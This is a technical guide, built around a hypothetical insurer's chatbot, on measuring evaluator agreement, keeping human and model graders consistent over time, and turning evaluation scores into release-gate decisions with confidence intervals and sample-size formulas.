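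Gwet also showed that AC1 is less biased than kappa as an estimate of "true" reliability. Vach and Gerke reply that he defined the true value within the same model he used to derive AC1, so it isn't surprising that AC1 comes closer to it.

Other researchers side with Gwet. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) concludes that AC1 is always an appropriate choice because it stays close to observed agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, makes a similar case using diagnoses of personality disorders. Four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of one disorder, and the lowest kappa among the pairs was 0.57, while the lowest AC1 was 0.76. But staying close to percentage agreement is an advantage only if percentage agreement is a good measure, and the radiologists' case shows that it may not be.

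For a release decision, Vach and Gerke have the better argument. The insurer mainly needs to know whether its evaluators recognise the same bad replies, and AC1 can be high even when they don't. Kappa is safer, provided the counts appear beside it so that readers can see when rare failures have lowered it.

### Ordered scores and more than two evaluators

Unweighted kappa counts every disagreement equally. That works for a yes/no criterion, but the insurer scores plain wording on three levels, and awarding 2 points instead of 1 is a smaller disagreement than awarding 2 instead of 0. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) gives partial credit when scores are close. With the common quadratic weights, a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

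Weighted kappa can be much higher than plain kappa. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, used records of 149 patients whom two neurologists had placed in four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for only 64 patients, or 43%, which gives a plain kappa of 0.21. Quadratic weighting raises kappa to 0.52 because it gives partial credit for near agreement, and the neurologists were only one class apart in 64 of their 85 disagreements. One neurologist also classified 84 patients as certain cases, while the other classified 44 that way. Neither coefficient shows that one was readier to make the diagnosis, so it's also worth comparing how many cases each evaluator puts in each class.

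The choice of coefficient can also change which criterion looks most reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a model grader on chatbot conversations and found that it matched the reference verdict far more often on factual accuracy than on naturalness. After correcting for chance, they report a plain kappa of 0.64 for factual accuracy and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.72 for naturalness. They warn against ranking the two because the weighted version gives credit for near misses.

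Both versions of kappa are for two evaluators. The insurer may have six, with a different pair reading each conversation. *Krippendorff's alpha*, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out, handles any number of evaluators by working with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha works for yes/no verdicts, ordered levels and numerical scores because the user decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. It also works when some scores are missing, because it uses whichever pairs of scores exist.

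For numerical scores, such as the insurer's rubric totals, another option is the *intraclass correlation*. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between replies and how much from the evaluators. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) describes six forms and explains that the right one depends on the study's design and how the scores will be used. The choice depends partly on whether the result should describe a single evaluator or the average of several. It also depends on whether it matters if one evaluator always scores two points lower than everyone else, which doesn't affect a ranking of replies but does affect how many reach a fixed pass mark.

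| Scores | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two evaluators, yes/no or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two evaluators, ordered levels | Weighted kappa |
| Several evaluators who each score only some replies | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical totals | Intraclass correlation |

The insurer should calculate agreement separately for each criterion. A good average could hide a criterion that nobody understands.

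### Averaging several evaluators

If one evaluator's scores aren't reliable enough, the insurer can average the scores of several. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, applies to longer tests, also predicts the effect of adding evaluators:

reliability of the average = K × r ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r)

If one evaluator's scores have a reliability of 0.50, the combined scores of two evaluators have a reliability of 0.67, three 0.75, five 0.83 and ten 0.91. Going from one evaluator to three raises reliability by 0.25, while adding two more raises it by only 0.08.

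The formula can also estimate the reliability of one person's scores from the reliability of a group's average. If the reliabilities of 0.941 to 0.957 in Li and colleagues' comparison of grading scales describe the average of all 12 students, one student's scores would have a reliability of only about 0.57 to 0.65.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that evaluators are about equally reliable and make unrelated mistakes. Averaging works because one person's harsh score tends to offset another's generous one. If all three of the insurer's evaluators believe that customers have 60 days to report damage when the policy allows 30, they'll agree on the wrong verdict, and averaging their scores won't correct it.

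### More evaluators or more questions

Scores can vary because of the test questions and chance differences in the assistant's answers, as well as the evaluators. A new version of the assistant may look better because the test happened to include questions it handles well, or because it gave a lucky answer that it wouldn't give again. A *generalisability study* estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. A D-study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable different evaluation designs would be.

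Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula for a test in which every evaluator scores every reply. Applied to versions of the assistant, it is:

G = version variance ÷ (version variance + error)

error = (version × question) ÷ Q + (version × evaluator) ÷ E + remainder ÷ (Q × E)

Q is the number of questions and E is the number of evaluators. Version variance measures real differences between versions. The version × question term is large if different versions do well on different questions, and the version × evaluator term is large if evaluators disagree about which version is better. The remainder includes lucky answers and careless scoring. G is 1 if there is no error.

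Suppose the insurer has scored several past versions and estimates the version variance at 10, the version × question variance at 200 and the remainder at 300. It can afford 400 scores per version. The best use of them depends on the version × evaluator variance:

| Design | G if evaluators often prefer different versions (variance 12) | G if they rarely do (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 2 evaluators | 0.56 | 0.82 |
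| 100 questions, 4 evaluators | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 50 questions, 8 evaluators | 0.62 | 0.67 |

If evaluators often prefer different versions, the insurer should use four evaluators and fewer questions; otherwise, it should keep two evaluators and ask more questions. Eight evaluators are too many in either case, because 50 questions are a poor sample of what customers ask. The insurer could also try to reduce disagreement by clarifying the rubric, which may cost less than hiring two more people.

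These estimates need suitable data. An insurer that has tested only two versions can't say much about how versions differ in general. If the assistant answers each question only once, nobody can tell a lucky answer from a real strength on that question. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore recommends repeated runs, in which each version answers the same questions several times.

### What counts as good agreement

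Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale from Landis and Koch's paper. On that scale, agreement is "poor" if kappa is negative, "slight" from 0 to 0.20, "fair" above 0.20 and up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above 0.80.

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the two neurologists, without deriving them from the consequences of a wrong diagnosis or any other practical test. The neurologists' agreement is "fair" by plain kappa (0.21) but "moderate" by weighted kappa (0.52), so the label depends on the coefficient. It also depends on the scale, since a kappa of 0.80 is "substantial" for Landis and Koch but "excellent" on a scale by the statistician Joseph Fleiss.

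The labels are even less suitable for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa on the same data. Vach and Gerke advise against applying them to AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. A team that did so could move from "moderate" to "almost perfect" just by switching from kappa to AC1, as the insurer would with its mostly passing sample.

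Kappa is also imprecise when the sample is small. The insurer's kappa of 0.44 comes from 100 replies, of which only 15 received a "fail" from anyone. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial". Because that interval includes 0.60, a rule that kappa must exceed 0.60 would be hard to apply.

A more sensible cut-off would depend on how much harm an evaluator's mistake could do. The insurer might accept a kappa of 0.50 for plain wording, where a mistake does little harm and averaging scores can help. It should require much better agreement on whether a reply contains a false deadline, because a false deadline could cause a customer to lose a claim.

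### Error and reasonable disagreement

Low agreement doesn't always mean someone made a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear instructions, from disagreement that reflects people's different experiences and beliefs. How much of each to expect depends on the task. Whether a reply mentions the 30-day limit has one right answer, so if evaluators disagree, at least one of them made a mistake. Whether an explanation is in plain English is less clear-cut, because some cases are borderline. Whether a reply sounds condescending depends partly on the reader, so a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old may disagree and both be right about how it would sound to them.

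Model graders show some sign of this pattern too. Rao and Callison-Burch had two model graders score AI-written research reports. The graders disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis but only 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

Scores on subjective criteria still contain noise, so the insurer can't treat every disagreement as a difference of opinion. It could ask the evaluators to score some of the same replies again a week later, without showing them their earlier verdicts. An evaluator who changes her verdict is probably unsure or inattentive. If two evaluators who disagreed both repeat their verdicts, they may really see the reply differently, and their reasons should help show whether they are reading the rubric differently or reacting differently to the reply.

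For subjective qualities, *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends keeping the spread of scores and comparing it across groups of evaluators. A majority vote could hide the fact that most older customers dislike a reply that younger ones think is fine. For objective errors with serious consequences, the review recommends treating substantial disagreement as a warning and sending the case to an expert. If two evaluators pass a reply and a third notices a false deadline, someone should check the policy rather than rely on a majority vote, because the third evaluator may have read more carefully.

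### Agreement on the wrong thing

A test is reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate.

Evaluators can agree and still be wrong if they share a bias. For example, people or model graders comparing two replies may favour whichever one they see first. If they all do this, their agreement coefficient will rise. Showing each pair again in the opposite order exposes the bias, because a biased evaluator will then prefer the other reply.

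Trying too hard to raise agreement can also damage validity. Kraus and Kroll recount a university project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting consistent classifications and succeeded. But their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights, which few viewers would have accepted.

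The insurer could make the same mistake when scoring plain wording. Its evaluators might disagree about what counts as an unexplained insurance term, so the team could replace the criterion with "No sentence is longer than 20 words". The evaluators would then agree almost every time, but a customer could still read a reply made of short sentences and not understand what her policy covers. To find out whether the criterion measures clarity, the insurer would have to ask some customers to read the replies and explain what they'd do next.

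## Keeping evaluators and model graders consistent over time

An agreement coefficient applies only to the evaluators who produced the scores and the rubric they used. The hypothetical insurer might hire two new evaluators in April, reword a criterion in May and move its model grader to a newer model in June. Any of these changes could shift the 90% pass rate even if the assistant stayed the same.

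### Training evaluators

The insurer needs claims specialists to score cover, exclusions and deadlines, and people outside the trade to score how plain the wording is. Among qualified people, it may matter less who does the scoring. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on AI replies to health questions. Differences in individual strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians didn't disagree any less within their own specialty, but the study had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had judged, so it could have missed a real effect.

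New evaluators start with the rubric and about a dozen replies that a specialist has scored and explained. About half of these examples should be fails, since a trainee who sees mostly good replies learns to expect a pass. Rao and Callison-Burch balance the examples they give a model grader for the same reason. Kraus and Kroll also recommend practice rounds where someone is available to answer questions, and short sessions, because tired people make more mistakes.

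Next, everyone scores the same 40 replies alone, so that a confident colleague can't sway the others. The evaluation lead calculates agreement on each criterion, and the group discusses the replies they scored differently. If someone made a mistake, explaining it is enough, but if the wording is ambiguous, the team should rewrite the criterion. Differences of opinion can stand. After any rewrite, the group needs to score 40 new replies, because everyone already knows the agreed scores for the old ones.

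Certification is a final test on replies the evaluator hasn't seen. The invented insurer might require an evaluator to catch at least 19 of 20 false statements about cover or deadlines, and accept a lower standard on plain wording. An evaluator who passes on wording but not on cover can score only wording.

Direct evidence that this routine improves the scoring of AI outputs is thin, and the best support comes from essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared trained human markers with 11 model graders on four sets of English school essays. The two human markers' average scores differed by 0.7–1.0% of the scale, while the model graders' averages spanned 15–33% of it. Eleven graders would be expected to span a wider range than two, but the gap remained large after Sunkavalli adjusted for this. The study had no untrained human markers, so it can't show how much training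 contributed to the trained markers' consistency.

### Checks during daily scoring

An evaluator who passed certification in January may be rushing by November. To detect this, the evaluation lead hides *check items*, which are replies with known correct verdicts, among the day's conversations. About half should contain a known fault. If they mirrored live conversations, where 90% of replies deserve a pass, an evaluator who passed everything would get 90% of them right. A few misses are weak evidence of a problem, because someone who judges 95% of replies correctly will still misjudge two or more out of ten about 9% of the time.

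Check items cover only faults that somebody has already identified. To catch other faults, a second evaluator independently scores a random sample of conversations. In a step called *adjudication*, a third person settles the disagreements without knowing who gave which verdict. The settled cases make good training examples because real evaluators found them difficult.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted a medical benchmark for Japan. Two physicians independently scored AI replies, and a physician-led group resolved their disagreements. The two physicians initially agreed with a kappa of only 0.51, so without this step the reference verdict would often have depended on which physician scored the reply. The physicians also reviewed the criteria without knowing whether the wording came from a machine translation, a model or a specialist.

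The insurer needs similar *blinding* when it compares two versions of its assistant. An evaluator who knows that the product head wants to release the new version may judge its replies more generously. The evaluation lead should mix the two versions' replies and remove model names and dates. Evaluators may still recognise a version by its style. Asking them afterwards to guess which version each reply came from gives some idea of how well the blinding worked. If it worked, they should be right only about half the time.

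### Separating evaluator drift from a change in the system

Evaluator drift is well documented among people who mark essays, according to Sunkavalli, but there is little comparable research on people who score AI outputs. Even careful evaluators can drift. Someone who has read thousands of polished replies may start to find an ordinary one poor, and colleagues who sit together may develop unwritten rules. If the whole team drifts in the same direction, its agreement coefficient stays high and doesn't reveal the change.

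Suppose the insurer's pass rate was 90% in January and is 84% in June. The evaluation lead picks 100 January replies at random and mixes them, undated, into the replies being graded in June. If about 90 pass, the evaluators probably haven't changed. If only about 84 pass, the evaluators have probably become stricter, and the assistant may be as good as it was in January.

Some verdicts change by chance when replies are rescored. If the number of passes falls from 90 to 84, perhaps nine replies went from pass to fail and three went from fail to pass. Even without drift, 12 changes would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time, so the lead should rescore more replies before blaming the evaluators. The sample must also include replies that failed in January, because those that passed partly by luck will tend to do worse on a second reading. Evaluators also need the policy terms that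 applied in January, or they will mark answers that were correct then as wrong.

Rescoring can't show whether the assistant got worse or customers began asking harder questions. To find out, the insurer can ask the assistant a fixed set of test questions again and have the evaluators score the old and new answers together.

Rescoring also works for model graders. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixes a fixed set of human-scored items into the grader's work. Changes in the product can't affect those items, so if the grader's scores for them move away from the human scores, the grader must have changed. Li's method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 test runs after a switch from one Gemini model to another. When Li made the grader's instructions stricter, which also made the product appear to get worse, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance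 test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, so a team should either test on dates fixed in advance or use a method built for continuous checking.

### Rubric versions

Evaluators should record the rubric's version number with each score. Suppose the insurer's old assistant passed 90% of conversations under rubric 1.0. The team then adds a rule in rubric 1.1 that a necessary question, such as asking which policy the customer has, counts as meeting the cover criteria. The new assistant passes 93% under rubric 1.1, which is higher than the old assistant's original 90% but lower than the 95% the old assistant gets when evaluators rescore its replies under 1.1.

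Without that common set, nobody could tell how much of the three-point rise came from the rubric. Evaluators should score the set under both editions in the same week, so that drift isn't confused with the effect of the new wording. Half the evaluators can score each reply under 1.0 and the other half under 1.1, swapping editions for the next reply.

Hisada and colleagues tested the effect of changing a rubric by having a model grader score identical replies from 18 models under a machine-translated rubric and under their version adapted for Japan. Verdicts changed on 7.3% of the criteria worded the same in both, which shows the grader's own inconsistency, and on 17.7% of the reworded criteria. One reply, which told a user with chest pain to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number, scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, which called for Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the adapted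 one.

The average score across the whole benchmark rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 because gains and losses partly cancelled out, and the models finished in much the same order. A team that compared only the averages could have concluded that the two rubrics were interchangeable.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, offers unusually detailed evidence on whether a model grader can replace experts. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later medical benchmark. Physicians wrote the criteria specifically for each conversation, about ten on average. They gave each criterion points, positive for something a good reply should contain and negative for an error. The most severe penalties are −8 to −10. HealthBench calculates a reply's score the same way as the insurer's rubric.

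Rubrics written by experts still contained mistakes. In the 79 conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted, one criterion deducted eight points for correct first-aid instructions. Another rubric both awarded seven points and deducted ten for stopping the same medication, because nobody had reconciled the criteria that different physicians had written. More than a third of the problems the team corrected during quality control came from the original benchmark.

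To test the scoring, two to five physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion in each of 29,511 cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases and agreed in 77.5%. Chance alone would produce agreement about 65% of the time, because 77% of all verdicts were passes.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the model grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts, close to how well physicians matched one another. *Health-SCORE* (2026) gives the results by theme, such as emergency referrals or working with health data. GPT-4.1 equalled or beat the average physician in five of seven themes and never fell into the bottom third. Google's Gemma-4-31B did about as well as a grader in *MeditronFO* (2026), scoring 0.698 compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

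These comparisons cover only 34 general criteria that HealthBench reuses across many conversations. They don't test the tens of thousands of criteria that are each specific to one case, and a grader can behave differently on those. *MeditronFO* had Gemma score replies from a model that OpenAI had already evaluated with GPT-4.1. Gemma's score was 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1's on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hard subset, but 6.4 points lower on the general criteria. The differences went in both directions, so no single correction could make the two graders' scores comparable. The insurer should check a grader separately on each criterion it will score.

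A grader's measured accuracy also depends on which human judgments it is compared with. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, the same grader had a macro F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another. Using adjudicated verdicts can also make a grader look better than people. Hisada and colleagues' chosen grader agreed with the adjudicated verdicts at a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.51 between the two physicians, but adjudication had already removed many of the individual physicians' lapses from those verdicts.

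### RAND's comparison with non-experts

RAND, a US research organisation, compared model graders with people who weren't experts in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026). The study used four sets of expert-scored material: school essays, biology answers, an AI agent's attempts to order DNA, and AI replies to harmful requests. It defined error as the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale.

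The simplest method put the whole rubric into one prompt. The researchers compared it with weaker baseline graders on two sets. With GPT-4.1, the error fell from 12.9% to 3.8% on the DNA task and from 34.6% to 9.8% on harmful requests. The baseline graders also received the whole rubric in one prompt, so the improvement came from using stronger models.

More elaborate prompts often increased error. On harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 23.5% when another model split the rubric into smaller criteria, and to 43.6% when a model rewrote it. This fits the earlier evidence against model-written criteria, but it isn't strong evidence against separate criteria written by people. Sunkavalli found that making a separate request for each official essay criterion roughly halved the halo effect in a group of cheaper graders.

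The comparison with non-experts was a small pilot. Three administrative assistants scored 47 essays each after some training, and three research assistants scored 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could easily be chance. The researchers roughly estimated that the model cost over a thousand times less. Three people per task are too few to establish how well non-experts do in general, and the pilot provides no evidence on whether a model could replace a claims specialist. The insurer could reasonably try a model grader first on plain wording, which general staff would otherwise grade.

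### When the grader model changes

Model graders don't get tired, but a provider can replace one overnight. Sunkavalli had successive models score the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000:

| Change of grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
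| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Newer models were sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient, so a team can't guess the direction in advance. Rescoring 20 fixed essays would catch each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but catching the smallest would take about 100 essays.

Correlation with human scores can miss the problem because it doesn't measure whether a grader is consistently too strict. All 12 graders in the study had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores differed by up to 219 points. With a pass mark of 600, one strict grader wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Adjusting its scores using 100 human-scored essays cut that to 10%, but the grader then wrongly passed another 16%. Sunkavalli concluded that none of these graders should make pass/fail decisions alone.

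Adjusting a new grader's scores doesn't always help. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new graders score research proposals. After an update, one Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still discussed each proposal's particular faults. A new Gemma model was harsher than the old one on weak proposals and more generous on strong ones, so adding or subtracting a constant couldn't restore the old scores.

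Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new grader with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before relying on it. If more than half the scores are identical, the team shouldn't use the grader. If the new grader ranks the items differently from the old one, by more than the grader's normal inconsistency, the team should rescore past outputs or keep the old grader. If only the average score has changed, adjusting the scores may be enough. They settled on these cut-offs after seeing some of their data, though the procedure then gave sensible diagnoses for two further pairs of models.

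A newer grader may also keep its predecessor's biases. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger graders were less affected by the order and length of answers, but still affected. Repeated judgements added little when the errors were related. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, the grader was too generous on average and recognised only 14% of the replies that were too long.

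The insurer should therefore ask its provider for a fixed model version and make any replacement pass the same certification that a new employee must pass. It also needs a tested substitute in case the model becomes unavailable. One of Sunkavalli's graders became unavailable partway through the study, before it had scored the English essays.

### Which conversations people should read

Ideally, the insurer would send people the conversations that are hardest to judge, but these are difficult to identify in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict physician disagreement from features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Their best model using these features scored 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Physicians disagreed most about borderline replies, but nobody knows a reply is borderline until several people have judged it. Missing context or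 an ambiguous question was a more useful sign, and more than doubled the odds of disagreement.

The invented insurer can let a model grader score all 200 daily conversations, once the grader has passed certification, and have a person read any conversation that meets one of these conditions:

- The grader fails the reply on any criterion that would make it unfit to send, such as a false statement about cover.
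- The grader answers "cannot judge", or the customer's question leaves out something the answer depends on.
- The customer complains.
- The conversation falls into a random sample of 20 from all the rest.

Suppose a person takes six minutes to read a conversation and costs $40 an hour, which comes to $4 per conversation. Reading all 200 conversations each day would cost $800. For the model grader, the table uses Li's price of $0.00156 per call, with one call for each of the five criteria. All the other figures are invented.

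| Daily work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Failed replies, unclear cases and complaints | 30 conversations | $120 |
| Random sample of the rest | 20 conversations | $80 |
| Hidden check items | 5 replies | $20 |
| Second scores | 10 conversations | $40 |
| Adjudication by a specialist at $80 an hour | 2 cases, 15 minutes each | $40 |
| Model grader, including 20 fixed replies to detect changes | 1,100 calls | $1.72 |
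| Total | | About $302 |

The rule saves about $500 a day. Validating the grader beforehand, with two people each scoring 300 replies, would cost $2,400, or roughly five days' savings. Longer conversations would raise the cost of running the grader, but even at ten times the price it would be a small part of the total.

The random sample is needed because graders tend to be lenient. If the grader wrongly passes five bad replies a day, or 35 a week, the sample will catch about four of them each week. That is too few to protect individual customers, but enough to reveal a problem within a few weeks.

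The insurer also has to weight the sample correctly. Its 20 conversations represent 170, so each failure found there counts as 8.5. If people confirm 18 failures among the 30 selected conversations and find one in the sample, the estimate is 26.5 failures and a pass rate of about 87%. Without weighting, the count would be 19 failures and the pass rate 90.5%. A single day's estimate is very rough, so the insurer should combine several weeks of results. If the sample keeps turning up false deadlines, people should go back to checking deadlines in all 200 conversations until the insurer has a grader that can find them.

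## Turning scores into a decision to pass or block

The invented insurer is now judging a new version of its assistant. On the same 500 test questions, evaluators passed 450 of the current version's replies (90%) and 440 of the new version's (88%). The product head thinks the two versions are about equally good, while the chief risk officer thinks the new one is worse. Either could be right, because a difference of ten replies might be due to chance. They can avoid this argument by using a release gate, provided they agreed in advance on what to do with a result like this.

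### The parts of a gate

A gate needs a version to compare against, usually the one now in use. Frontier developers make such comparisons too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model's risk partly by noting that it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. But if each version is compared only with the last, small falls can add up. Five releases that each lose two points would take the insurer's score from 90% to 80%, and a gate that tolerates a fall of almost three points would pass them all. The insurer therefore also sets a fixed floor of 85%.

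The blocking threshold is a fall of three points from the current version's score. The new version did worse than the current one on 22 questions and better on 12, a net loss of ten. Allowing for chance, the true fall is plausibly between 0.1 and 3.9 points (a 90% confidence interval). The version would pass if that whole range were below three points, and the gate would stop the release automatically if it were all above. Because the range includes three, a person has to decide whether to score more questions, try the version on a few customers or refuse it.

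Some teams pass any version whose scores show no statistically significant fall. That rule rewards weak testing, because a 20-question test will rarely detect a significant fall. Under the insurer's rule, a small test produces a wide range that someone has to address.

Automatic blocks suit results that need little interpretation, such as a reply that shows a customer someone else's personal data. The insurer's gate looks like this:

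| Measure | Release stops automatically | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, all questions | Range entirely above a 3-point fall, or pass rate under 85% | Range includes a 3-point fall |
| Pass rate, customers writing in a second language | Range entirely above a 5-point fall | Range includes a 5-point fall |
| Harmful replies (false statements about cover, deadlines or sums) | More than 3% of replies | A kind of false statement that the current version doesn't make |
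| Another customer's personal data | One confirmed case | One suspected case |

The team has to settle all of this before anyone sees the results. A product head who has seen the 88% can find sincere reasons why a four-point fall would be tolerable, or why the questions about flood cover were unfair. If people can choose afterwards which questions count, they can turn almost any result into a pass. The dated record should therefore include the thresholds, the number of questions and the permitted grounds for dropping a question. If a threshold turns out to be silly, the insurer can change it for the next release.

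### What an average hides

Suppose one customer in ten writes to the insurer in a second language, and 90% of the current version's replies pass in both groups. With another candidate version, 92% of replies to fluent writers pass and 76% of replies to the rest. Its average pass rate is 90.4%, slightly better than before, although the smaller group gets a bad reply more than twice as often.

A separate limit catches this only if the test includes enough questions from those customers. If 50 of the 500 questions came from the group, the margin of error for the group would be about six points either way. With 300 questions from the group, it would be about 2.5 points, so the insurer should collect extra questions from these customers and give them less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

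Critical failures similarly need their own limit, because a version that fixed 20 curt replies but introduced ten false deadlines would have a higher pass rate.

Each extra limit is another chance to stop a good release by mistake. If five independent limits each wrongly stopped 5% of good releases, together they would stop about 23%. With a limit on every product line, age group and region, the insurer could release very little, so it should reserve automatic limits for the groups and failures where the harm would be serious.

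### Wrongful passes and wrongful blocks

A *wrongful pass* approves a release that is worse than the threshold allows, and a *wrongful block* stops one that was good enough. At the insurer, a wrongful pass may cause customers to lose their claims, while a wrongful block leaves them with a slower assistant and the insurer with a larger bill. For a test of a given size, a stricter threshold reduces wrongful passes but increases wrongful blocks. Reducing both requires a larger or more precise test.

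This standard formula gives the number of outputs needed from each version when the two versions answer different questions:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates that the test should be able to tell apart, and z₁ and z₂ are values from the normal distribution that set the two error rates. A one-sided 5% test is common. It checks only for a fall in the pass rate and wrongly reports a fall for 5% of versions that are equally good, which makes z₁ 1.645. It is also common to choose 80% *power*, so that the test detects a real fall of the stated size 80% of the time, which makes z₂ 0.842. With these values, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 6.18.

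Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% requires 6.18 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.10², or about 155 outputs per version. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% requires 6.18 × (0.09 + 0.113) ÷ 0.03², or about 1,400. The smaller fall needs about nine times as many outputs because the formula squares the difference. At the $4 per reading assumed earlier, detecting it would cost about $11,200 for both versions. The insurer scores 200 conversations on an ordinary day. With that many for each version, it could reliably detect only a fall of about nine points or more.

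These conventional settings favour release. They let through 20% of versions with the full fall and wrongly block only 5% of versions that are as good as the current one. An insurer that worries more about customers than delays can swap the two error rates without scoring more replies, because the formula uses only the sum of the z values. With 155 outputs per version, it would then block at an observed fall of about three points instead of six. Rerunning a failed test until it passes undoes any choice of error rates, since each attempt gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

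Asking both versions the same questions makes the test cheaper. Some questions are hard for any assistant, and with separate sets, one version may simply draw more of them. With a shared set, only the questions on which the verdicts differ matter:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] ÷ (b − c)²

In this formula, b is the share of questions that only the old version passes, and c is the share that only the new version passes. Suppose b is 5% and c is 2%, which is again a fall of three points. The insurer then needs about 475 questions, or 950 readings, and the cost drops from $11,200 to $3,800.

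The insurer saves more when the versions succeed and fail together more often. If their verdicts were unrelated, b would be 11.7% and c 8.7%, and the formula would again give about 1,400. Replies that vary from run to run move the result toward that figure, so averaging over repeated runs helps here too.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose testers try 300 times to make the assistant reveal another customer's data, and every attempt fails. The true success rate could still be close to 1%, because at that rate the chance of 300 failed attempts in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If n attempts all fail, the highest success rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is about 3 ÷ n. If 20 of the insurer's 200 daily conversations included such an attempt, a 1% success rate would mean a leak every five days on average.

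To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like the ones they tried. If all 3,000 were variations on one attack, the testers would learn very little about other kinds.

A rule that blocks the release after one confirmed leak also gets stricter as the number of test attempts grows. A version that leaks in 0.1% of attempts has a 26% chance of failing a test of 300 attempts and a 95% chance of failing one of 3,000. A team under pressure to release would have good reason to test less, so the gate should fix both the number of attempts and the number of permitted leaks.

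### When evaluators make mistakes

These calculations treat the evaluators' verdicts as correct. Suppose that 2% of the new version's replies are truly harmful, and that evaluators catch 90% of those but wrongly flag 3% of the rest. Out of 1,000 replies, they flag 18 of the 20 harmful ones and about 29 of the 980 harmless ones. The measured rate is 4.7%, above the insurer's 3% limit, so the gate blocks a version that should have passed.

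If the insurer knows how often its evaluators make each mistake, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, the true rate is (4.74% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%), or 2%. A team can estimate both error rates from hidden check items, but the corrected result is very sensitive to those rates. If the insurer believed that the false-flag rate was 2%, it would calculate a true rate of 3.1% and block the release, while a false-flag rate of 4% would give a true rate of 0.9%. A team that saw nine false flags among 300 harmless check items could say only that the false-flag rate was probably between 1.4% and 5.6%.

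When harmful replies are rare, it's more practical to have a specialist recheck every flag. The specialist reads about 47 replies out of 1,000 and, if her verdicts are right, confirms 18 as harmful. Dividing 18 by the 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 20 harmful replies, or 2%. This estimate no longer depends on the false-flag rate, but overestimating the catch rate would still make the assistant look safer than it is.

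Comparing two versions doesn't remove the problem, even if the evaluators make the same mistakes on both. If the true rate of harmful replies doubled from 2% to 4%, the measured rate would rise only from 4.7% to 6.5%, an increase of about 38%.

### Ruling out a dangerous capability

The insurer can directly score the replies it worries about, but tests for dangerous capabilities measure only a proxy, so even a precise score may not settle whether the model is dangerous.

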